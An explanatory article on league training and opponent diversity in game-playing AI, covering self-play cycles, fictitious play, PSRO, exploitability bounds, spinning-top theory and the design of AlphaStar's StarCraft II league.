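# League training and opponent diversity as preparation for unseen and human opponents

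## Self-play, equilibrium and what it means to be ready for an unseen opponent

League training prepares an AI agent for competitive games by having it practise against frozen copies of its earlier versions and against other agents trained purely to find its weaknesses. The best-known example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that defeated professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II. Developers use league training because they want an agent that can cope with opponents it has never met, and in most games the opponents they care about are people.

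It is unclear whether league training prepares an agent for unseen opponents. An agent can beat every program in its training population and still lose to a person who uses an unusual strategy. Other strong agents have learned without a league or without records of human play, so it is also unclear how much human data contributes. Some people hope to make AI systems safer by building them without knowledge of people, which should make it harder for the systems to outwit us. Games allow a direct test of this idea, because we can count how often an agent that never saw a human game beats human players.

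### Policies, best responses and exploitability

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In modern systems the rule is usually a neural network, but in rock-paper-scissors it can be just three numbers, the probabilities of throwing rock, paper and scissors. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the game is zero-sum, because whatever one player gains the other loses.

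Take a player who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response to this player is the policy that scores highest against that particular mixture. To find it, multiply each possible result by how often it comes up:

| Reply | Against rock (½) | Against paper (¼) | Against scissors (¼) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −¼ | +¼ | 0 |
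| Paper | +½ | 0 | −¼ | +¼ |
| Scissors | −½ | +¼ | 0 | −¼ |

Paper is the best response, and it earns a quarter of a point per round on average. In a hundred rounds, the player who favors rock can expect to lose 25 points to an opponent who has noticed.

A player who throws each option a third of the time has no such weakness, because every reply to that mixture averages zero. When both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, an average result that each side can guarantee whatever the other does. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero.

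Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that security. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define it as the value of the game minus the policy's payoff against its worst-case opponent. The half-rock player therefore has an exploitability of ¼, a player who always throws rock has 1, and the even mixture has 0.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

In self-play, an agent trains against its own current policy, so its opponent is always at the right level. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that once a learner beats a fixed opponent in almost every game, the results no longer show which changes are improvements. Self-play avoids this problem, and it has produced very strong chess and Go programs.

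But self-play assumes that if each new version beats the last one, it also beats all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts by always playing rock and moves at each step to the best response to its current policy will switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Every version beats its predecessor in every round, so a developer who tracked only that win rate would see steady progress, even though the agent's exploitability was 1 the whole time.

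According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad overview of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, where players move in turn and see everything. When information is hidden or the players' interests are not strictly opposed, self-play can oscillate and leave the agent easy to exploit. Rock-paper-scissors counts as a hidden-information game because both players commit before either sees the other's throw.

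Fictitious play, which George Brown suggested in a 1949 RAND report, is an older procedure that deals with the circling. Each player still chooses a best response at every step, but to the average of all the opponent's past moves instead of only the latest one. Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the results of these average strategies approach the value of the game.

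In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players open with rock and settle ties between equally good replies in the order rock, paper, scissors. Each then throws paper three times, scissors five times and rock seven times, continuing in ever longer runs. The average strategy has an exploitability of 2/9, or about 0.22, after nine throws and 0.07 after a hundred. Cloud and colleagues plotted this path and found that it spirals slowly in toward the equilibrium. They also proved that with ties broken at random, exploitability in this game shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as much play. In their variant, each player prepares for the reply that the opponent is about to make, and exploitability shrinks as one over the number of rounds.

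Robinson's result concerns the average strategy. In any single round the player still throws rock, paper or scissors, and loses to an opponent who knows which one. If a developer runs something like fictitious play and then deploys only the latest policy, the theorem does not apply to that policy.

Fictitious self-play extends the idea to games too large to write out as a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) explains that the agents play one another, store the games, and learn their best responses from data that approximates play against the others' average strategy. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler approach in more recent work, which draws each training opponent at random from all earlier versions of the agent. This pool of past versions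 roughly approximates the average in Brown's procedure. Leagues start from such a pool and add more elaborate ways of choosing and creating opponents.

### What an equilibrium does and does not guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees only that the player's expected result will be no worse than the value of the game, against any opponent. This guarantee requires no information about the opponent, so in principle an agent could be safe against people without ever having seen one play.

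The guarantee covers the expected result, so an equilibrium player can still lose a given game through bad luck. It also requires the exact equilibrium. A policy that is only close to equilibrium can fall below the value of the game, on average, by as much as its exploitability.

An equilibrium strategy also doesn't guarantee winning by much. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture only breaks even on average against a player who always throws rock, while always throwing paper would win every round. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measures this gap in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game used in research. A near-equilibrium policy won 0.72 points per game against a poorly trained learning agent, only 30% of what a best response would have won. In the bidding game Liar's Dice the figure was 87%, so the gap can vary a great deal from game to game.

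The same match shows that a head-to-head result can hide how bad an agent is, even when the opponent is very strong. The learning agent's exploitability, averaged over the two seats, was 2.39 points per game, slightly worse than that of a policy that picks its moves at random. Its loss of 0.72 in the match made it look mediocre.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy loses even the basic protection. The definition of equilibrium covers only one player deviating at a time. In a three-player game, two players can deviate together, by agreement or by accident, and this can leave the third worse off even if it keeps to its equilibrium strategy.

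Players with shared goals face a different problem, because their equilibrium strategies may be incompatible. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Each convention is an equilibrium, but even a driver who follows one perfectly will crash into a driver who follows the other. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games because, as Cloud and colleagues note, combining one player's strategy from any equilibrium with the other player's strategy from any other also gives an equilibrium. Fictitious play converges in some games with many players, so an algorithm may well find an equilibrium even where playing it offers no safety with strangers.

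### From results to ratings

Most evidence about how agents do against people comes as a rating. The usual model is Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If a player has a rating lead of D points, the expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.316), or 0.76. In a game without draws, the stronger player should win about 76 games in a hundred. The official conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same figure.

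For each game, FIDE changes a player's rating by the difference between their actual and expected score, multiplied by a factor that is 20 for most established players below 2400. With that factor, a player rated 200 points above their opponent gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 15.2 for a defeat.

The rating system predicts results only from the differences between ratings. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) notes that adding the same constant to every rating leaves all the predictions unchanged. A rating that an agent earned against other programs therefore can't be used to predict its results against people unless some of those programs have also played people.

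The second is that a single number per player cannot represent a cycle. If three specialists in rock, paper and scissors play one another equally often, they all end up with the same rating. Elo therefore predicts an even contest in every pairing, even though one side always wins. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) concludes that Elo has no predictive power in such games.

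In practice the damage seems to be smaller than that. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that real game records often violate the assumptions behind Elo, yet Elo frequently predicted results better than more complicated models built to capture the violations. The paper attributes this to sparse data. When most pairs of players have met rarely or never, there are too few games to fit a richer model. So it is reasonable to treat a rating from a public ladder (a matchmaking system that rates players by their results) as a decent forecast of results against the kind of player found there. The rating is a much poorer guide to results against someone who sets out to beat one particular agent.

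### Four tests of readiness

In two-player zero-sum games, exploitability would show whether an agent is ready for an unseen opponent, but computing it exactly requires searching the entire game, which is infeasible for large games. Timbers and colleagues put two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at about 10^160 decision points and Go at about 10^170. Researchers instead test the agent against a selection of opponents, so the meaning of a good result depends largely on which opponents they choose. We can distinguish four kinds of test, roughly in order of severity.

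1. Opponents from the training population. The agent has practised against these very policies, so a high score shows mainly that the training did its job. In a population that only ever throws rock and paper, always-paper looks unbeatable.

2. Held-out artificial opponents, which the developers keep out of training and use only for testing. This is a fairer trial, but its worth depends on where the opponents come from. Programs built by the same recipe may share the same blind spots, and if none of them has discovered scissors, always-paper passes again.

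3. People who meet the agent once and do not know what it is. They bring human habits that may be absent from any artificial population. They also play their normal game, since they have no reason to try anything strange and no second game in which to use what they have learned.

4. People or programs that study the agent repeatedly. They can probe it, keep whatever works and practise it. This comes closest to facing a best response, and so to measuring exploitability.

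The list is not strictly ordered by difficulty. A good held-out program may be a harder opponent than an average person, and an agent could lose to the program and then do well on a public ladder. Opponents further down the list have more freedom to play in ways unfamiliar to the agent and, with repeated study, are better able to target that agent's mistakes.

Timbers and colleagues showed how a program can carry out the repeated study. If the agent's policy stays fixed, it becomes part of the environment, and finding its weaknesses becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem. They trained their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games, and then trained an exploiter against it, using the agent's own network to predict its moves. The Go agent was strong by the usual standard, winning every game against two established Go programs even without looking ahead,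 but the exploiter learned to beat it. The exploiter steered the game towards nearly full boards on which the agent predicted a win with high confidence and passed, ending the game in a loss for the agent.

The exploit depended on how computer Go environments score the final board. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the game to the victim, which is a reasonable objection to counting this as a defeat. But the victim had trained under the computer rules, and its estimate of who was winning under them was badly wrong.

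In chess, the exploiter made no progress against versions of the agent trained for 100,000 or more steps, although these were fairly weak by the standards of dedicated chess programs. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the exploiter won too rarely to learn, and its failure is only weak evidence that the agent has no weakness to exploit.

They also suggest measuring how much effort an exploit takes, because exploitability alone can mislead. A strong chess player with one obscure losing line and a player who resigns on the first move are both maximally exploitable, but only the first would be hard for most opponents to beat. By that measure, the Go agent improved when it had more time to search. The exploiter still found a way to win, but it needed considerably more training.

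## Games in which strategies beat one another in circles: diversity measures and the limits of guarantees

An exploiter trained against a finished agent reveals the agent's weaknesses too late for the agent to learn from them. Developers train the agent against a population of opponents so that these weaknesses appear during training. This works only if the population contains opponents that can exploit them, and such opponents are harder to find in games where strategies beat one another in circles.

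### Ratings and cycles in one table

The table shows rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, resigning at once, which loses to the other three. Each entry is the row strategy's score against the column strategy.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Resign | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +¼ |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +¼ |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +¼ |
| Resign | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −¾ |

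Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any table of this kind splits into a rating part and a cyclic part. Write φ(v, w) for the score of v against w, and f(v) for v's average against the whole population, itself included. Then

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w).

The difference in brackets is the transitive part, in which the strategy with the higher rating always wins. The remainder, c(v, w), is the cyclic part. It averages zero for every strategy, so a win against one opponent is offset by losses to others. In the table, the ratings account for the wins over the resigner (¼ + ¾ = 1). They predict ties among rock, paper and scissors, so that whole cycle is in the remainder. If the entries are log-odds of winning instead of scores, a purely transitive table is the Elo model.

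The split depends on which strategies are in the population. Suppose a developer has only rock and paper. Rock averages −½ and paper +½. The difference of 1 equals paper's score against rock, so the cyclic part is zero. The game looks like purely a matter of skill, with paper the better strategy, even though paper would always lose to scissors.

If a population contains only rock and paper, rock always loses, and another million games between them would not reveal that it beats scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues point out more generally that an agent that seems outclassed may belong to a cycle that the population only partly covers. Without further assumptions about the game, we can conclude little about strategies outside a population from the results inside it, so the developer needs new opponents.

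### Policy-space response oracles

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a general procedure for producing them, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is any method that returns a good reply to a given set of opponents. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Give each player one starting policy, such as moving at random.
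2. Play the policies against one another and enter the average results in a payoff table.
3. Work out a probability for each policy in the table. The usual choice is an equilibrium of the table, treated as a small game in which a move consists of picking a policy.
4. Freeze the opponents and use reinforcement learning to train a new policy against them, drawing each opponent with the probability from step 3. The result is an approximate best response.
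5. Add the new policy to the population, play the missing games, and return to step 3.

With an equilibrium in step 3 and exact best responses in step 4, this is an older method called the double oracle algorithm, which always reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, it takes two additions:

| Population | Equilibrium of the table | Exploitability of that equilibrium | Lowest exploitability of any mixture |
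|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | 1 | ⅓ |
| Rock, paper, scissors | ⅓ each | 0 | 0 |

*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the quantity in the last column population exploitability. With rock and paper available, the safest mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper, which loses a third of a point per round to paper or to scissors. But the two-by-two table gives no reason to choose this mixture, because scissors is missing. The table's equilibrium is pure paper, which is as exploitable as pure rock was.

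Yao and colleagues proved that in finite games population exploitability never rises during PSRO and eventually reaches zero. But the exploitability of the equilibrium computed from the payoff table can rise from one round to the next, so a developer who stops early may deploy a worse mixture than the previous round's, even though the population is no worse.

By the end, the population contained every strategy in the game. Lanctot and colleagues note that this can be necessary in the worst case, which would make the method unworkable for large games. They also cite evidence that many games need fewer strategies at equilibrium as episodes get longer or more of the hidden information is revealed. The convergence proof does not show how many policies a particular game will need.

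PSRO covers several familiar methods, depending on the probabilities in step 3. Putting all the probability on the newest finished policy produces the circling from rock to paper to scissors, while giving all earlier policies equal probability produces fictitious play.

Equilibrium weights have a drawback for an agent that will play against people. Policies outside the equilibrium get a probability of zero, so the new policy never practises against them and may never see situations that only they produce in training, but that a beginner could easily produce. Lanctot and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability for every policy. For example, if a tenth of the training games were split evenly among ten policies, each would appear in at least one game in a hundred. This helps the agent prepare for weak or odd opponents already in the population, but it doesn't add missing ones.

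### How many opponents a game needs

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people enjoy have a common shape, and that this shape determines how large a population must be. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in circles. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play superbly and few ways to lose to everyone. It is wide in the middle, where players have many styles, each good against some and bad against others.

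The argument for this shape is that people keep playing a game when practice improves their results and more than one style is worth trying.

The paper proves that very long cycles exist in a wide class of games. Two players can use their early moves to signal which strategies they are following, then play out a win or a loss according to a list fixed in advance. The list can contain any pattern of results, including one giant cycle. In Go, each player can send at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on one half of the board, which gives a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The paper acknowledges that people are unlikely to play like this, and the proof doesn't establish the shape of the top.

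Czarnecki and colleagues tested for the predicted shape in experiments. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, so they sampled about 1,000 programs per game, varying how far each looked ahead and the random seed it used. The sample included programs that tried to lose. They played the programs against one another in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and very small versions of Go, Hex and Quoridor. All these games showed the predicted shape, with the widest cycles at middling strength.

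The programs that tried to lose guaranteed some of the narrowing at the bottom, and 3×3 Go is very different from the 19×19 game. The evidence is also thin for games with hidden information, which include StarCraft, Dota 2 and Stratego. In all the board games, both players see everything. In Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game with three cards, the cycles widened as play improved. StarCraft II was the only game with hidden information that fitted the pattern, but its data came from AlphaStar's league, and the paper warns that the shape reflects how the league grew rather than StarCraft itself.

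Games that do fit can differ in other ways. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found a strong correlation between the number of cycles and a strategy's strength in the AlphaStar data and in some artificial games, but not in Hex.

Records of real games support the hypothesis for chess. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the shape in every year it examined and on different online platforms. There was most cycling between ratings of 1300 and 1700, roughly club level. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape for xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

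### What the spinning-top theorems require

The paper's theorems on population size assume an idealised game whose strategies form layers. Every strategy beats everything in the layers below, and cycles occur only within a layer. A developer repeatedly replaces one member of a fixed-size population with a new strategy that beats every current member. If the strongest member is above the widest layer, progress is guaranteed as long as the population is at least as large as that member's layer. If every member is below the widest layer, the guarantee requires a population at least as large as the widest layer.

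A strategy that beats the population's strongest member can't come from a lower layer. It may come from the same layer, but only a limited number of times before the population has covered that layer. After that, any strategy that beats every member must come from a higher layer.

Real games are less tidy, so Czarnecki and colleagues group strategies into Nash clusters. They find an equilibrium of the whole payoff table, and the strategies it uses form the strongest cluster. They then remove those strategies and repeat with the rest. In the four-strategy table above, rock, paper and scissors form the strongest cluster, and resigning is a cluster of its own. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a training population includes an entire cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the population belongs to a stronger cluster.

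A developer can't check this condition, because measuring the layers or clusters would require searching the whole game. Training also tends to raise an agent's average win rate, and an agent with a good average may still lose to some members of the population. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore present the theorems as an explanation of why populations of limited size can work in practice.

Their simulations used the looser condition. They started with the weakest sampled programs and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest program that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, which varied by game, nearly all runs reached the strongest strategies. In the disc game, an artificial and entirely cyclic game, no population size was enough.

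If real games had strict layers, a strong enough agent would beat every style of club player without having played one. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect success against artificial opponents to carry over to people. The theorem for real games guarantees only that a stronger cluster does at least as well as a weaker one when each plays its best mixture. A particular strong agent can still lose to a particular weak one, as attackers later showed with Go programs.

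Czarnecki and colleagues argue that an agent which first learns to imitate people, or which has a built-in search procedure, starts higher up the spinning top, where it is narrower and a smaller population is enough. On this account, human games reduce the computation needed for training, but an agent without them could reach the same strength given a large enough population.

### Acting differently and getting different results

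Nobody can list the opponents a population lacks, so many methods give new policies a bonus for differing from existing ones, though it is hard to define what counts as different.

Balduzzi and colleagues count only differences that win games. If p(i) is the probability of agent i in the equilibrium of the population, the effective diversity of the population is

d = Σ p(i) p(j) max(φ(i, j), 0),

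summed over all pairs. In rock-paper-scissors there are three winning pairings, each with weight 1/9, so d = ⅓. Adding the resigner changes nothing, because its equilibrium probability is zero. For rock and paper alone, the equilibrium is pure paper and d = 0.

To increase this quantity, they train each agent in the equilibrium only against opponents that it already beats or ties. Training agents to fix their weaknesses can make the population less varied. For example, training rock to do better against paper makes it more like scissors, and if paper and scissors get the same treatment, all three drift towards the middle.

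They tested the method in Colonel Blotto, with ten coins to spread over three areas, and in a related game called differentiable Lotto. With equal computation, it produced stronger populations than self-play, fictitious play or PSRO with equilibrium weights. The populations played only one another, so the comparison did not measure how they would do against an unseen opponent. In Blotto, keeping every old version from self-play did slightly better than either fictitious play or ordinary PSRO. Yao and colleagues add that training only against beaten opponents can converge without reaching an equilibrium.

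Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, distinguish between acting differently and getting different results. They define the behavioural diversity of a new policy π′ as

B(π′) = D(ρ(π′, E) ‖ ρ(π, E)).

E is the opponents' equilibrium mixture and π is the player's current mixture. The distribution ρ gives how often each combination of situation and action comes up, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. In a game where each player moves once, B compares only the probabilities of the moves.

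Response diversity looks only at scores. If the vector a lists the new policy's scores against the current opponents, and A is the payoff table of the existing policies, then

R(π′) = min over β of ‖Aᵀβ − a‖²,

where β ranges over all mixtures of existing policies. R is the squared distance between the new policy's scores and the closest scores that the population can already produce.

In the earlier population of rock and paper, with the same two as opponents, rock scores (0, −1) and paper scores (1, 0). Scissors would score (−1, 1). The closest existing mixture is half rock and half paper, which scores (½, −½), so scissors has a response diversity of 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. The missing strategy gets a large bonus, as it should. But resigning, which scores (−1, −1), also gets a bonus of 1, because it loses in a way that neither rock nor paper does. Yao and colleagues object more generally that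 the bonus encourages policies to lose on purpose unless developers tune it carefully.

Response diversity can also miss a useful difference. If rock is the only opponent, a player who mixes paper and scissors equally breaks even on average, just as rock does, so R is zero. Against paper, though, rock loses every round, while the mixture gains an average of half a point per round. A measure of behavioural diversity would detect the difference, but it would also reward many changes that don't affect the result, such as walking in a circle before making the same move.

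Liu and colleagues add both bonuses to the usual reward for winning. Of the methods they compared, theirs produced the least exploitable populations in a matrix game and an artificial cyclic game. Its populations also had the largest goal difference against opponents of various levels in Google Research Football, a simulated football game.

### Whether diversity lowers exploitability

Yao and colleagues proved that widening the range of scores a population can produce is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering its exploitability. Rock-paper-scissors shows why it isn't sufficient. Suppose the range is measured only against rock. One population contains only the even mixture of all three throws, which averages 0 against rock. Another contains paper and scissors, whose mixtures can average anything from −1 to +1. The second population is far more diverse by the response measure, but its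 safest mixture has an exploitability of ⅓, compared with 0 for the even mixture.

Their alternative rewards a new policy for its distance from every mixture of existing policies, measured by how the policies act in the whole game. Enlarging this set of mixtures cannot raise population exploitability, which is zero exactly when the set contains an equilibrium. In their experiments, PSRO with this bonus produced significantly less exploitable policies than earlier variants did.

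Enlarging the set never makes the population easier to exploit, but it can be wasted effort. A strategy that always resigns is also outside the mixtures of rock, paper and scissors, so adding it enlarges the set without making the population any safer.

More recent results suggest that such waste is common. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) compared its method of expanding a population with that of Yao and colleagues in games including Leduc poker and Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids. With matched budgets, the newer method reached lower population exploitability, and the paper concludes that favouring diverse additions is not reliable by itself. Adding a small diversity bonus to the newer method's search for candidate policies helped most in Leduc poker, with small or inconsistent gains elsewhere. Diversity seems useful for generating candidates,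 but a developer still needs another way to tell which ones make the population harder to exploit.

These comparisons use games small enough for researchers to measure exploitability directly. In StarCraft or Go, they have to estimate it by attacking the agent.

### What a trained attacker can establish

If an attacker gains 0.4 points per game beyond the value of the game, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.4, subject to sampling error. It may be much higher, because a better attacker could exist. Results against humans also give a lower bound. Suppose a fair game has no draws, a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and one person reliably wins 60% of games against an agent with a fixed policy. The agent's exploitability is then at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

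Timbers and colleagues tested how close a trained attacker comes to the best possible result in games where they could calculate that result exactly. In Leduc poker, their neural-network attacker achieved 93% of the maximum against a learning agent and 86% against random play. In two-player Texas hold'em with a limited choice of bets, it reached 99% against random play but only 69% against a player who always calls, which is a very simple strategy.

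An older attack, which combines a short search with rules of thumb for poker, had the opposite results. It achieved 99% of the maximum against the player who always calls, because its rule of thumb describes that player exactly, but only 65% against random play. Running only one of these attacks would have badly underestimated how exploitable one of the two players was. It makes sense to run several different attacks and report the highest score, which is still a lower bound on exploitability.

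These attackers also had an unusual advantage, since they could consult the victim's policy while searching. An attacker without that access may find less, and in a large game nobody knows what fraction of the maximum it has reached. If every attack fails, the lower bound is zero, which holds for any agent. A failed attack is more informative when the same method has succeeded against comparable agents, because we then know it can find weaknesses of that kind.

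### Beyond two players with opposed interests

Most of the guarantees above assume two players with strictly opposed interests. Suppose PSRO trains the two drivers from the narrow road, starting with policies that choose a side at random. Either side is then an equally good reply, so the new policies may both keep left. The equilibrium of the table can then be for both to keep left, and the best response to that is to keep left again. PSRO has converged to an equilibrium of the full game, but the drivers it trained will crash into anyone who keeps right.

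Lanctot and colleagues call this overfitting to a specific equilibrium and warn that it can happen whenever there are more than two players or the players' interests are not strictly opposed. They found a similar problem in agents that learned side by side without any population. Each agent adapted so closely to its training partners that it did not generalise well to other policies, and the problem was worse when the agents could see less of their surroundings.

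The computation gets harder too. With 20 policies per player, a two-player payoff table has 400 entries and a five-player table has 3.2 million. An equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum table is quick to compute, but no known method for general games is fast in every case.

Exploitability is a poor guide when players need to cooperate, because the worst possible partner is a saboteur. A driver who prepared only for saboteurs, for example, would not drive at all. Human partners are usually trying to help, though they may follow a different convention, so an agent needs to prepare for plausible partners rather than the worst ones. The theorems above don't establish which partners are plausible.

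## AlphaStar: how the league was built and what each part contributed

DeepMind built AlphaStar's league by training the main agents, which were meant to play against people, alongside exploiters, and by keeping past versions of both as opponents. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the design and try to measure how much each part helped.

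In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base, raises an army and tries to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Players see only what is near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is doing. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes, and at each step AlphaStar has roughly 10^26 possible actions. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that the game supports up to 12 players. AlphaStar plays only two-player matches, which are zero-sum.

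Strategies in the game easily form cycles, in which each strategy beats the next. A player who attacks early tends to beat one who spends everything on economic growth. A player who builds defences can stop the early attack, but then falls behind one who spends everything on growth.

New strategies are also hard to discover by trial and error. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more games when it first tries aircraft, so training pushes it back to ground units before it learns to use aircraft well. DeepMind dealt with this partly by starting every learner from a supervised policy, a network trained to imitate human games.

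### Twelve learners and their frozen copies

Twelve learners trained side by side for 44 days. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. From time to time each learner saved a copy of itself with its weights frozen, and the copy joined the league as a permanent member. By the end DeepMind had created almost 900 members. For each learner, training repeated the same steps:

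1. A central coordinator chooses an opponent, using rules that depend on the learner's type and its record against each member.
2. The two play, and the learner gets +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Reinforcement learning adjusts its weights so that it wins more often against the opponents it is getting.
3. The coordinator updates its table of win rates.
4. If the learner meets the conditions for its type, it adds a frozen copy to the league. An exploiter may then start again from the supervised policy.

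| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP against the whole league; 15% PFSP against forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | The current main agents, or their older copies if the exploiter rarely wins | PFSP against the whole league |
| Adds a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every member in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
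| Starts again | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with a probability of 25% |

Each learner processed about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which describes a later StarCraft project, calculates that main exploiters restarted about once a day and league exploiters about every two days on average.

In self-play, a main agent plays the latest main agents of all three races, including itself. Forgotten opponents are older copies of main agents that it can no longer beat. If there are no forgotten opponents or strong past exploiters, the 15% of games meant for them goes to self-play, which then makes up half of the agent's games.

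A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents. It can rely on a single trick that any other opponent would beat, and the trick is still useful because the main agents have to learn to counter it. If its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays about half its games against older copies of the main agents, because it would learn little from always losing. A league exploiter looks for strategies that no member of the league can beat.

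Resetting exploiters to human-like play keeps them varied, because each may then find a different attack. Without resets, an exploiter could spend weeks refining the same one. Main agents are never reset because they need to accumulate counters to every attack the exploiters have found.

The league resembles PSRO, but its coordinator doesn't compute an equilibrium to choose opponents, and the main agents keep learning while their opponents change. PSRO's convergence proofs therefore don't apply to the league. Even if they did, they wouldn't cover the single main agent per race that DeepMind tested against people.

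### Prioritized fictitious self-play

Ordinary fictitious self-play, with its random draw of opponents, wastes many games on old copies that the learner beats almost every time. Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) uses the learner's record instead. If the learner's win rate against member B is x(B), the probability of playing B is

P(B) = f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C)),

where the sum runs over all the candidates C. The function f determines which opponents get more games. The default is

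f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p,

which favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly the larger p is. The alternative is

f_var(x) = x(1 − x),

which is highest for opponents that the learner beats half the time. Suppose a learner has three possible opponents and wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against them. With p = 2, the two weightings work out as follows:

| Win rate | (1 − x)² | Share of games | x(1 − x) | Share of games |
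|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

The default weighting matters most when an exploiter finds something new. In a league of 100 members, a main agent might win 95% of its games against 99 of them and 20% against a new exploiter. Its average win rate would be 94%. An agent trained to raise that average would gain little from learning to beat the exploiter, which it would meet in only one game in a hundred. With (1 − x)² weighting, the exploiter takes up 72% of the agent's games. Once the agent wins half of those, the share falls to 50%, and it keeps falling as the agent improves.

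Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as a smooth approximation to maximizing the agent's worst result instead of its average. But it covers only the worst result against members of the league. PFSP can make an agent practise against the most dangerous of these, while the exploiters are needed to find dangerous opponents the league doesn't yet contain.

The weighting x(1 − x) suits learners that are losing badly. Main exploiters use it when they play older copies of the main agents, and struggling main agents also use it.

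Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) pushes the main agents to become generalists, whereas Balduzzi and colleagues kept their agents specialised. The main agents don't need to specialise because the exploiters supply the league's specialists.

### What the exploiters and past versions added

DeepMind tested the parts of the league in a much smaller setting, with Protoss against Protoss on one map and 10 billion training steps, about a twentieth of the full run. Unless a test required something else, the league contained only main agents, which split their games equally between self-play and PFSP. The ratings come from games against 57 test agents: the first 20 Protoss main agents and the first 20 Protoss league exploiters from the full league, plus 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies.

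| League | Main agents' Elo |
|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 |
| With main exploiters | 1693 |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 |

With a total gain of 284 points on the paper's rating scale, the agent trained with both types of exploiter should win about three in four games against the agent trained with neither.

The choice of test agents may have favoured the larger leagues. Twenty of the 57 were league exploiters, so a main agent that had trained with league exploiters had practised against similar opponents. In the full league, each learner had its own hardware. If DeepMind did the same in the small tests, the leagues with exploiters used more computing power overall, which may explain some of the gain.

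The paper compares whole leagues by relative population performance. Every member of league A plays every member of league B, which gives a table of A's win rates. The measure is A's expected win rate when each league then plays its best mixture of members. A score of 50% means the leagues are evenly matched. The league with both types of exploiter apparently scored 62%, the one with main exploiters 35%, and the one with main agents alone 6%. Vinyals and colleagues treat this as a measure of exploitability, though the only possible attackers are members of the other league.

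Another set of tests compared ways of choosing opponents in a league of main agents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play and PFSP | 1540 | About 70% |
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
| PFSP only | 1273 | About 70% |
| Fictitious self-play only | 1143 | About 70% |

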